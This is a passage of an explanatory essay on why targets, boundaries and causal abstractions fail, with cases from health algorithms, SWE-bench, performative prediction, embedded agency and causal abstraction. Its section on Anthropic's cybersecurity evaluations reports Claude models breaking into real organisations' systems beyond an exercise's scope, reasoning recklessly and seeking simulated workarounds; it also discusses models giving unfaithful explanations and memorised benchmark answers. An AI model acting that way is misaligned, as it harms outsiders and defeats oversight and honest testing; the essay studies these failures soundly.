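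To test how the choice of target affected the results, the researchers trained new models in the same way on the same data and changed only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. A developer who compared these two models on cost would have kept the wrong one, because the patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the chronic-conditions model.

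The manufacturer, Optum, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%. New York's regulators asked Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported that Optum's owner, UnitedHealth, defended the product.

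*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later used this case to test AEquity, a method for spotting a badly chosen target. AEquity used 1,024 patient records, a small part of the data, to choose between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. The check could therefore require little data, but it can only find a better target if someone has already recorded one.

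Cost was an inaccurate measure of need even before the algorithm began to select on it, so the abstraction was invalid without any Goodhart effect in the strict sense.

### When passing the tests stopped meaning solving the problem

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024. AI developers widely used it to compare their models. Each problem came from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of the issue and changes the code. It succeeds if the new code passes tests that the model has not seen, which is a proxy for solving the problem.

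OpenAI's audit *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) covered 138 problems, or 27.6% of the benchmark, selected because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and a further 5.1% had other faults.

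OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole set. It represents 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If a model without inside knowledge could pass none of them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best published score had just risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The flawed problems would have affected comparisons much less when models could solve only a small share of the set. Near the top, they made up a good part of the problems still unsolved. The tests stayed the same while the models improved, and this pushed the proxy into a range where it worked badly, much as in the extremal effect.

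Models had also been trained on some of the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce a solution or specific wording from at least some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's later release history. Memorization could therefore help a model pass tests that wrongly reject some correct solutions. OpenAI did not determine how much memorization raised scores, but it stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

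It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. A later OpenAI audit found serious problems in that benchmark too, affecting about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

### Whether any fixed target can last

Developers can replace a benchmark or retrain a model on a better label. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that such repairs will not be enough for powerful autonomous systems, because any fixed encoding of human values will eventually stop fitting the world. The claim covers reward models, written principles and utility functions inferred from behaviour.

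The first comes from David Hume, who argued that facts about what people do cannot by themselves establish what they ought to do. Someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the record of the choice looks the same in each case. This is true, but engineers need a reliable inference more than a logical proof. Doctors, for example, infer diseases from symptoms that do not entail them. The comparison is limited, because a later test can often confirm a diagnosis. Spizzirri asks how anyone would know that a specification had captured objective moral facts, even if such facts exist.

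The second premise is Isaiah Berlin's view that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure. A utility function puts all outcomes on one scale, so it would misrepresent such values. A system could keep several objectives separate, but Spizzirri points out that it must still weigh them or choose arbitrarily whenever it acts. People face the same difficulty, and Spizzirri accepts that a system with a continually revised target would too, so this premise gives little reason to object to fixed targets in particular.

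Spizzirri's third premise is that a system's own operation creates situations its designers could not anticipate when they fixed its values. Spizzirri calls this the "extended frame problem", after the frame problem in logic. This premise explains why a target that was once adequate becomes inadequate over time.

Spizzirri thinks the three problems are worse together than alone, because a remedy for one depends on something that another rules out. For instance, keeping several objectives helps with conflicting values only if those objectives keep their meaning. Collecting more data about preferences fails if people still answer in outdated terms. Spizzirri says this does not prove that fixed targets can never work, and accepts them for limited tools under outside monitoring.

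Much of the argument depends on whether the third premise describes more than ordinary distribution shift. Spizzirri says it does, because the categories themselves change meaning, and gives the example of "transparency". Developers train a system to explain itself clearly, and it later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer.

Suppose that 95 in 100 clear explanations were faithful during training and only 60 in 100 are now. A record of clarity alone would show no change. A record that also covered faithfulness would show an ordinary change in the mix, like the change from easy requests to hard ones. Whether this counts as distribution shift therefore depends on how much detail is used to describe the situation. The fact that the system caused the change isn't special either, since it also caused a change when the requests it had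 mishandled came back the next day.

More ratings of clarity would not help, just as more records of cost would not have revealed need. But someone could start to measure faithfulness and retrain on that. Obermeyer and colleagues made a similar change when they replaced the label. Spizzirri claims that the distinction between clarity and faithfulness did not exist when developers encoded the value, but the developers could have included it, because people have long known that a fluent explanation may not give the real reason.

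Another of Spizzirri's examples is harder to reduce in this way. Once millions of people use AI to write, they have to settle when honesty requires them to reveal it. If they have no agreed answer, there is nothing yet to measure, and new data can only record their disagreement. This does differ from distribution shift, because people first have to decide what they want. (A value can also lose its meaning when the concept it refers to disappears, which is a matter of ontology.)

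Spizzirri also argues that regular retraining is not a full solution, because each update fixes the target again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result counts against this as a general claim, because in their model a series of fixed targets is enough if the updates keep pace with the robot. But the person in their model always knows what matters, and Spizzirri doubts that anyone working with the old concepts would. The disagreement is about whether people can recognise new considerations as quickly as the system creates them.

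The evidence does not yet settle whether this argument is right. Spizzirri cites findings that models with tools and some autonomy misbehaved more than ordinary tests had suggested. That fits the argument, but by Spizzirri's account all the main current methods use closed targets, so there is no open system to compare them with. Spizzirri proposes that the theory would be proved wrong if a system with a fixed target and fixed concepts stayed aligned as it became more capable, gained autonomy and met new situations.

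### Is this only a misspecified reward?

Objective failure is sometimes what researchers already call "reward misspecification," meaning that the reward does not express what its designers want. The health algorithm is an example, because its developers chose the wrong quantity to predict.

It fits the recommender less well. The recommender's target was sensible until the system had moved the world past the best point, and would have remained harmless if the system had been unable to affect diversity or well-being. The fault therefore depended on the state of the world and the available actions as well as the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant similarly say that a causal Goodhart effect does not require a mistaken understanding of the original relationships. They also list mistaken understanding and lack of foresight among its causes, which complicates the point, but a windmill builder could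 measure the wind correctly and still change it by building.

A defender of the older term could reply that the recommender's target was misspecified from the first day, because a correct reward must give the right ranking in every state the system could bring about. But almost any usable proxy fails that standard, so the label doesn't help decide which proxies are safe to use for now. *Embedded Agency* describes Goodhart's law as amplifying misspecification, so both ideas can be kept. The gap between the target and the goal may exist from the start, but the harm depends on how strongly the system optimizes the target and which states it can reach.

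The choice of term also affects what designers do. If they think only of a misspecified reward, they will try to specify the reward correctly before launch. The recommender's designers could have done that and still needed to change the target halfway through, when both the target and overall utility had been rising steadily.

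## Boundaries that leave out what matters

A frame can include everything people value in its objective and still fail because its boundary leaves out, or holds fixed, something that affects which action is best.

The frame may omit a variable, such as the number of customers who left the bakery without bread. It may omit an effect of the system on its surroundings, as the baker's frame did when her discount led regulars to come late. Or it may misplace the boundary between the system and the world, for example by treating real computers as part of a test.

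### The treatment missing from the pneumonia data

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One model was a list of readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death.

Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors considered them to be in particular danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care. The data recorded the asthma but not the care, so the model could not have distinguished an asthma patient in intensive care from one at home. A hospital that sent asthma patients home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the treatment that kept the risk low.

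The project's most accurate model was a neural network. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. These figures could not reveal the problem, because the test patients had also received the usual care. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% is right about the test patients, and testing it on more patients treated the same way would only confirm the prediction. The test measured how well the models predicted deaths under the doctors' existing decisions, but the hospitals wanted to use the predictions to change those decisions.

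The researchers decided the neural network was too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected the asthma rule by hand, but nobody could read the network to find out what else it had learned in the same way.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, argue that a model can't learn what nobody measured, and that later optimisation can't fully compensate. Even measuring the missing variable may not be enough. If every asthma patient in the records had gone to intensive care, adding a column for intensive care would explain their low death rate, but the records would still include no asthma patients treated at home. The hospital would have to estimate the risk of treating them at home from another source, such as its doctors' knowledge.

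### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. They call such predictions performative.

Suppose a walk-in clinic publishes a daily forecast of how many patients will come, and some people stay away when the forecast is high. If the forecast is f, 100 − 0.5f patients come. The clinic's forecasting model has no variable for this effect. After each day, the clinic retrains the model on that day's count, so the next forecast equals that count.

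If a forecast of f patients leads to 100 − 0.5f arrivals, a forecast of 100 leads to 50 arrivals. Using 50 as the next forecast leads to 75 arrivals, and using 75 leads to 62.5. The forecasts settle near 66.7, where the forecast equals the number of arrivals because f = 100 − 0.5f when f = 100/1.5.

Now suppose people respond more strongly, so that 100 − 1.2f patients come. A forecast of 100/2.2, or about 45.5, would still come true. But if the clinic starts with a forecast of 50, the following forecasts are 40, 52, 37.6 and 54.9. Each round of retraining puts the forecast on the other side of 45.5 and 1.2 times as far away, whereas with the weaker response each round halved the distance.

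Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. For losses that are smooth and curve upwards enough, repeated retraining reaches a stable model if

ε < γ / β,

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. For squared error in the clinic example, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The response of 0.5 meets it and the response of 1.2 doesn't.

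The clinic could discover the effect by recording each forecast next to the arrivals. With the stronger response, 40 patients came when the forecast was 50, and 52 came when it was 40. If the relationship is a straight line, the clinic can calculate it from those two days and immediately publish 45.5, the forecast that would match the arrivals. Someone who saw only the arrivals might think demand was unusually erratic.

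The clinic could also move its forecast only halfway towards each new count. Starting from 50, it would publish 45, 45.5 and so on, and the swings would disappear. But the omission would be harder to notice, because once a forecast settles it is right every day, and no one could tell from the error figures that people are staying away because of it. In the milder case about 33 people a day stay away, and some of them may need a doctor.

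### When harm makes a model look better

*When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) examines the medical version of this problem and shows that doctors' use of a model can harm patients while the model still separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones well.

Suppose doctors give a demanding cancer treatment to 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. Within a year, 40 of the first group and 20 of the second die. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a higher risk of death for patients with fast-growing tumours. Doctors then stop giving these patients the treatment because they expect it to do little good. The treatment had been helping them a great deal, and without it 70 of the next 100 die within a year.

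The model has improved by a common measure, which is how often it ranks a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, counting ties as half. This rose from 62% before the change to 75% after it, because the extra deaths were all among patients the model had marked as high-risk.

A calibration check, which compares predicted death rates with actual ones, would show a problem here because the model predicted that 40% of these patients would die, and 70% did. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the model will predict 70%, doctors will continue to withhold the treatment, and the prediction will keep coming true.

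Another weakness of monitoring calibration is that the predictions would also have become wrong if doctors had responded to the high risk with extra care and saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because using it hasn't changed what happens to patients. The hospital therefore has to compare how patients fare with and without the model, because accuracy doesn't measure that difference.

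### Agents that are part of their own problem

The clinic and the hospital can repair their frames by adding the effect they left out. *Embedded Agency* describes a deeper problem, which is that standard theories of rational choice assume a clear boundary between an agent and its environment, but real agents have none.

The survey explains this with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he observes only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game it might turn out to be. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy acts in the real world, and she is part of the world she is trying to change.

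Alexei's situation matches that of AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so AIXI could not exist inside any of the environments it considers. *Embedded Agency* calls such agents "dualistic".

An embedded agent like Emmy differs in four ways. She has no well-defined channels for input and output. She is smaller than her environment, so she can't store a complete model of it. She can reason about and improve herself. And she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, so things in the world can alter or damage her reasoning.

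These differences cause trouble even in a trivial choice. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about how much each choice would earn. It is programmed to take the $5 if it proves that taking the $5 would earn $5 and taking the $10 would earn nothing.

This absurd statement is provable. If the agent found a proof of the statement, it would take the $5. The claim "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" would then be true in classical logic, which counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove that a statement is true if provable can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

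Alexei avoids this problem because his choice comes from outside the game. Emmy's choice is a fact about the world she lives in, so she may be able to work it out before she acts. The boundary around "the agent" can also be unclear. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, one of them might treat its decision as controlling both robots or only itself, and the best action may depend on which view it takes.

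Another example is a map of an unfinished road. The workers will see the map and build a different route to prove it wrong. No map can be accurate, because the map helps determine the route. The clinic faced a milder version of this problem, since at least one forecast would come true once people had read it.

People choosing between a $5 and a $10 note take the $10 without difficulty, and *Embedded Agency* uses this example to show that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how they do it. The survey doesn't predict that future machines will take the wrong note, and it is weak evidence about how often present systems fail. Its more practical lesson is that an agent inside the world must work with an incomplete model and can't assume that it stands outside the problem.

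### Real organisations inside an exercise

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a more concrete case of a misplaced boundary. Anthropic had tested its Claude models in exercises where they had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional organisation's computers. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, the computers could reach the internet. In six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

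The prompts didn't list which systems were in scope. They relied on the claim about internet access to set the boundary: if the claim had been true, everything the models could reach would have belonged to the exercise. *Agentic Problem Frames* uses a formula from requirements engineering that fits this well:

S, K ⊢ R.

A specification guarantees that a requirement will be met only if certain assumptions about the world are true. Here the requirement included leaving outsiders unharmed, and one assumption was that there was no internet connection. There was a connection, so the guarantee failed.

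Anthropic describes three ways the models classified their situation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. The model later worked out that its target was real and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' date was in 2026.

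In July, Anthropic said the models had believed the systems were part of the exercise, and judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew the claim about the models' beliefs in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also covers a fourth incident but analyzes only the original three in detail.

The reassessment focuses mostly on Mythos 5. When researchers showed the outputs from its run one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled its evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Its earlier assumption that it was in a simulation seems to have affected how it interpreted later evidence.

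Anthropic also restarted the run from selected points after adding evidence that the internet was real. In about 88% of restarts from one of these points, the model wrote that the target might be real, up from 11% without the added evidence. Yet it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of these restarts, about as often as before. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model's original course of action, but in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

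A misplaced boundary explains Opus 4.7's behavior better than Mythos 5's. Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but wrongly assumed it had permission, and it went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that it lacked permission. The added evidence made Mythos 5 much more likely to write that the target might be real, but hardly changed how often it acted outside the exercise, so a mistake about where the simulation ended can't fully explain its behavior. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness.

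The evidence about what the models believed is thin. Much of it is what they wrote while working or in answer to later questions, and the wording of those questions affected the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question described the answer as private. Tools for examining the model's internal activity gave only weak hints. Other language models classified much of the material, and researchers couldn't check every classification. The incidents were also too few and too varied to support a comparison between the models.

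METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate. Its November 2026 report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

It is hard to test whether newer models would do better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. The test may therefore fail to distinguish a model that can recognise a simulation from one that assumes everything is a simulation. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*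 (2026), the still newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

Stating the boundary helps, but the effect can fade. When researchers restarted Mythos 5's run with a reminder that only named systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

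### Cockpit doors and the last attack

People also draw boundaries around whatever went wrong most recently. Fischer, in *Hybrid Human-AI Socio-Technical Environments in the Digital Age*, gives the example of cockpit doors. After hijackers entered cockpits through flimsy doors on 11 September 2001, regulators and airlines introduced reinforced doors that pilots could lock from inside. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

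The designers had framed the problem as keeping intruders out of the cockpit, which a strong lock does. The lock protects passengers from a danger in the cabin, but it also keeps out the people who could help if the danger is at the controls. Fischer suggests that the designers should have aimed to maintain safe control of the cockpit whoever was in it.

This is easier to see after the crash, and Fischer asks whether such stories rely on hindsight. They partly do, but he also mentions records of pilot suicides in other countries that a wider review could have used, so the threat was foreseeable. Designers who considered it could still have kept the stronger doors and added a rule against leaving one pilot alone.

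After the crash, authorities required a flight attendant to enter the cockpit whenever a pilot left it. The rule addresses the case that had just occurred, but it also gives more people access to the cockpit, so its safety depends on assumptions about them too.

### Which omissions change the decision

No boundary can include everything. *Embedded Agency* makes the same point about any agent smaller than its world, and a frame that included everything would be useless. But it is fair to blame a frame for leaving out something that would change the decision. An engineer can often identify these omissions by varying what the frame leaves out and checking whether the decision changes.

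Suppose the clinic gets 100 patients a day before it publishes forecasts, and needs one nurse for every 25 patients. It plans to hire four. Suppose also that arrivals respond to the forecast f as 100 − af. If the forecasts settle, arrivals will settle at 100/(1 + a). With a = 0.02, about 98 patients come and the clinic still needs four nurses, so it can ignore the effect. With a = 0.5, about 67 come and it needs only three. The decision changes once a reaches one third, when arrivals fall to 75.

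The clinic therefore needs to know only whether a is safely below one third, not exactly how people respond. It needs to check again if more people start reading the forecast. A health official who wanted to find everyone who needs care would have to be stricter, because even the two people who stay away when a = 0.02 might matter.

This test only works for omissions somebody has thought of. No procedure can list every omission, but the assumptions a plan already relies on are a good place to start. Anthropic's exercises relied on the computers having no internet access, and the company says careful checks of the connections beforehand would have helped reveal the fault. Whether to run the exercises at all depended on this assumption, so it was worth checking even if everyone involved thought it was almost certainly true.

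## Causes described at the wrong level

The pneumonia records left out the treatment that kept asthma patients alive. A frame can also fail when it includes everything important but combines causes that the decision-maker needs to handle separately.

A causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of whatever directly affects it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) uses the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. The room is light if either bulb is on or daylight comes in. An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the model, this replaces the variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Taking out the first bulb, for instance, replaces its equation with "off". Intervening is different from observing. Someone who sees that the room is dark can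 infer that both bulbs are off, but darkening the room by covering the bulbs doesn't switch them off.

Causal grain is how finely a model describes causes and effects, and the right grain depends on what the decision-maker can do. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe an election with 99 voters and a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and the members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. To choose its advertisements, the campaign needs 12 probabilities, one for each group under each of the four combinations. A model that treats every voter separately needs 396 probabilities and leads to the same choice, so it is too fine. But if the campaign could also send someone to talk to a particular voter, a model with only group totals would be too coarse, because it couldn't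 represent that action.

### Two kinds of cholesterol

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines use cholesterol to show how describing a cause too coarsely can mislead. They suppose that LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL prevents it, but that researchers know only about total cholesterol, the sum of the two.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of LDL adds 2 to a patient's risk score and each unit of HDL subtracts 1. In past data, LDL made up four fifths of every change in total cholesterol (LDL plus HDL), so a rise of 10 meant 8 more units of LDL and 2 more of HDL, which added 16 − 2 = 14 to the score. An analyst who had only the totals would predict +14 for any treatment that raised the total by 10. But a new drug that raises HDL by 10 and leaves LDL unchanged would change the score by −10.

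| How the total rises by 10 | Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the past data | +8 | +2 | +14 |
| Equal amounts of each | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| LDL only | +10 | 0 | +20 |
| HDL only (the new drug) | 0 | +10 | −10 |

If LDL supplies a share p of a rise of 10 in total cholesterol, the score changes by 30p − 10, which can be anything from −10 to +20. "Raise total cholesterol by 10" therefore doesn't name a single intervention. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation "ambiguous".

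Total cholesterol was good enough for choosing between diets as long as every diet changed LDL and HDL in the same proportion. The drug made the abstraction invalid by adding an action that changed them in a different proportion, even though cholesterol still affected the heart in the same way. Monitoring the old diets could not have revealed this frame instability.

Spirtes and Scheines use probabilities instead of a score. In their version, each kind of cholesterol is either low or high, and the total is medium when one is high and the other low. The chance of heart disease is 80% for someone with high LDL and low HDL, and 10% for someone with the reverse. Their figures imply that 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease, but a treatment that brought the total to medium would produce a rate of 80% or 10%, depending on which kind it left high.

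A randomised trial might not reveal the problem. Researchers would have to use a particular treatment to change total cholesterol, and they might then report the effect of that treatment as the effect of total cholesterol. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, experiments with different diets reached opposite conclusions about whether higher total cholesterol raised or lowered the risk of heart disease.

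Methods that infer causes from observational data can go wrong too. In the example, HDL also causes a second illness, Disease 1, and LDL causes a third, Disease 2. Both diseases are associated with total cholesterol but not with each other. If the total caused both, they would tend to occur together. A method that assumes every intervention is unambiguous therefore concludes that changing the total has no effect on Disease 1. But a drug that raised the total by moving HDL from low to high would increase the rate of Disease 1 from 20% to 90%. A method that allows for ambiguous interventions returns "can't tell", which is less informative but correct.

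### Two routes to the same answer

Rubenstein and colleagues turned the requirement that the cholesterol model violates into a general test. Let L be a detailed causal model and H a coarse one. A map τ turns detailed states into coarse ones, and a second map, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. In the simplified notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the coarse model is consistent with the detailed one if, for every intervention i under consideration,

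τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)),

where "Run" means working out the values of all the variables. Intervening in the detailed model and then coarsening the result must give the same answer as coarsening the intervention and then carrying it out in the coarse model. If chance is involved, the two sides are probability distributions.

Suppose a patient has an LDL of 100 and an HDL of 50, so her risk score is 2 × 100 − 50 = 150, and suppose τ keeps only the total and the score. Setting LDL to 110 gives a total of 160 and a score of 170. Setting HDL to 60 gives the same total but a score of 140. In the coarse model, both interventions become "set the total to 160". The model has to give one score for that, so it will be wrong about at least one of the two interventions.

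Adding up causes is sometimes safe. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the averages of a set of causes and a set of effects form a consistent coarse model if every cause has the same total effect. In the cholesterol example, this would mean that a unit of LDL and a unit of HDL change the risk score by the same amount. Consistency also depends on which interventions are included, much as the conditions for merging states depend on the available actions. Adding an intervention can make a consistent model inconsistent, as the new drug did.

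The test has a loophole because an analyst can choose ω separately from τ. The analyst could translate the LDL treatment into "set the total to 160 and the score to 170" and the HDL treatment into "set the total to 160 and the score to 140". The coarse model would then pass, but only because the analyst had written the correct scores into the translation.

Beckers and Halpern illustrate how much this freedom allows with two models that share the same two variables. In the first model, one variable determines the other. In the second, neither affects the other. Each model counts as a transformation of the other if experimenters may set only the determining variable in the first model and must set both variables to the same value in the second. They remove this freedom by deriving ω from τ, so that the map between states determines which coarse intervention, if any, corresponds to each detailed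 one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) adopts this stricter definition, also on the grounds that the original is too flexible.

### Why a coarser cause can be better

Some philosophers think a coarse description of a cause can be the right one even when a finer one is available. Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would have pecked at a crimson one too, so "it was red" is a better account of the cause than "it was scarlet". Yablo proposed that a cause should include enough detail to account for the effect and no more, a requirement he called proportionality. James Woodward developed the idea in terms of interventions. On his account, a well-chosen description of a cause captures the changes that make a difference to the effect and leaves out the rest.

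Proportionality counts against citing total cholesterol as a cause, because it merges changes with opposite effects. It would also count against treating LDL from butter and LDL from cheese as separate causes if the source made no difference to the heart. The right level of detail depends on the effect being explained, so proportionality doesn't favour coarse descriptions in general. If the pigeon pecked harder at scarlet than at crimson, "red" would explain why it pecked but not how hard.

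The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues claim that a coarse description of a system can have stronger causal relationships than the detailed description underneath it. They call this causal emergence, and their original measure of it was effective information. *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) explains that an experimenter sets the system to each of its states with equal probability, and effective information is how much knowing the chosen state reduces uncertainty about the next one.

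Suppose a machine has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it moves at random to one of those three, and from D it stays in D. If an experimenter chooses each state a quarter of the time, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing she chose D removes all of that uncertainty, but knowing she chose A, B or C leaves about 1.58 bits. The effective information is therefore 2 − 0.75 × 1.58, or about 0.81 bits. If A, B and C are merged into one state, the machine has two states, each of which always leads to itself, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description scores higher because merging removes the random movement among A, B and C. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) compares coarse descriptions of this kind to error-correcting codes, which use redundancy to get a message through a noisy channel.

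Part of the increase comes from the experimenter choosing D more often in the coarse version, half the time instead of a quarter. If she chose D half the time in the detailed version, and A, B and C a sixth of the time each, the detailed description would also score exactly 1 bit.

*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), which defends the theory, reports a related objection from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If the measure is based on how often states actually occur, the coarse description no longer scores higher than the detailed one. The paper replies that this version of the measure is ordinary mutual information, which researchers do not traditionally treat as a measure of causation, and that the other measures it examined do show causal emergence. But the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports the concern that no evidence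 favours equal probabilities over others. It also reports the philosopher Dewhurst's view that Hoel's theory describes a kind of explanation and does not establish that coarse states have new causal powers.

In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel himself lists the original theory's reliance on effective information as an unresolved problem, although he thinks the measure underestimated emergence. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes later work that adds a requirement that coarse states predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy.

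A more basic problem for someone choosing a frame is that effective information doesn't depend on what the decision is for. If the machine injures people when it is in B, an operator who has to stop it in time needs to tell B from A and C, even though merging the three raises the score. Causal emergence may help explain why coarse sciences work so well, but a high score isn't evidence that an abstraction is valid for a particular decision.

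### When any map is allowed

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can also use causal abstraction to study what computation a neural network performs. They treat the network as the detailed model and a proposed algorithm as the coarse one, then test whether the two respond to interventions in the same way.

In one standard task, a network sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the objects either match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm checks each pair for a match, then compares the two results. To test whether a network works like this, researchers run it on two inputs, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and see whether its answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Networks usually spread information over many neurons, so researchers first search for a map that rearranges the activity into separate variables. Geiger and colleagues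 report that no direct grouping of neurons matched this algorithm in one trained network, but that a simple rotation of the activity was enough to find a match.

A rotation is a linear map, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that a suitable map then exists between any network and any algorithm, under five assumptions:

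- there are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text;
- different inputs always produce different activity in every layer;
- every layer has some pattern of activity that would produce each possible output;
- the steps of the algorithm can be fitted to the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

Here, "any algorithm" means any algorithm that, like the network, solves the task, however it reaches the right outputs. Roughly, the proof works because the network's activity still identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated map can use that information to work out what the algorithm would do, then select network activity that produces the required answer. Researchers then attribute to the network a computation that the map is, in effect, doing.

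Their experiments went further than the theorem by finding matches in networks that could not do the task. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a powerful non-linear map, the algorithm's predictions matched the network's responses 100% of the time, even when the network's weights were random. In one model that began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the match was nearly perfect from the start of training. With linear maps, the match improved as the model got better at the task.

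As a rough analogy, suppose someone records an LDL of 100 and an HDL of 50 as the single number 100,050 and calls it a "cholesterol index". A doctor could calculate the right risk for every treatment from this index, but only because it still contains both variables. Passing the consistency test is therefore weak evidence for an abstraction if its author could choose any map after seeing the system. The map, or the limited class of maps it is chosen from, needs an independent justification. This problem is less serious for the baker or the doctor, because the sales book and the blood test fix the map in advance, and that map can fail the test. The problem is more serious when someone claims to have found a particular concept or plan inside an AI system.

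Testing the map on new cases also helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the match was poor. They describe the map in their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They don't claim to have a principled way to weigh the two.

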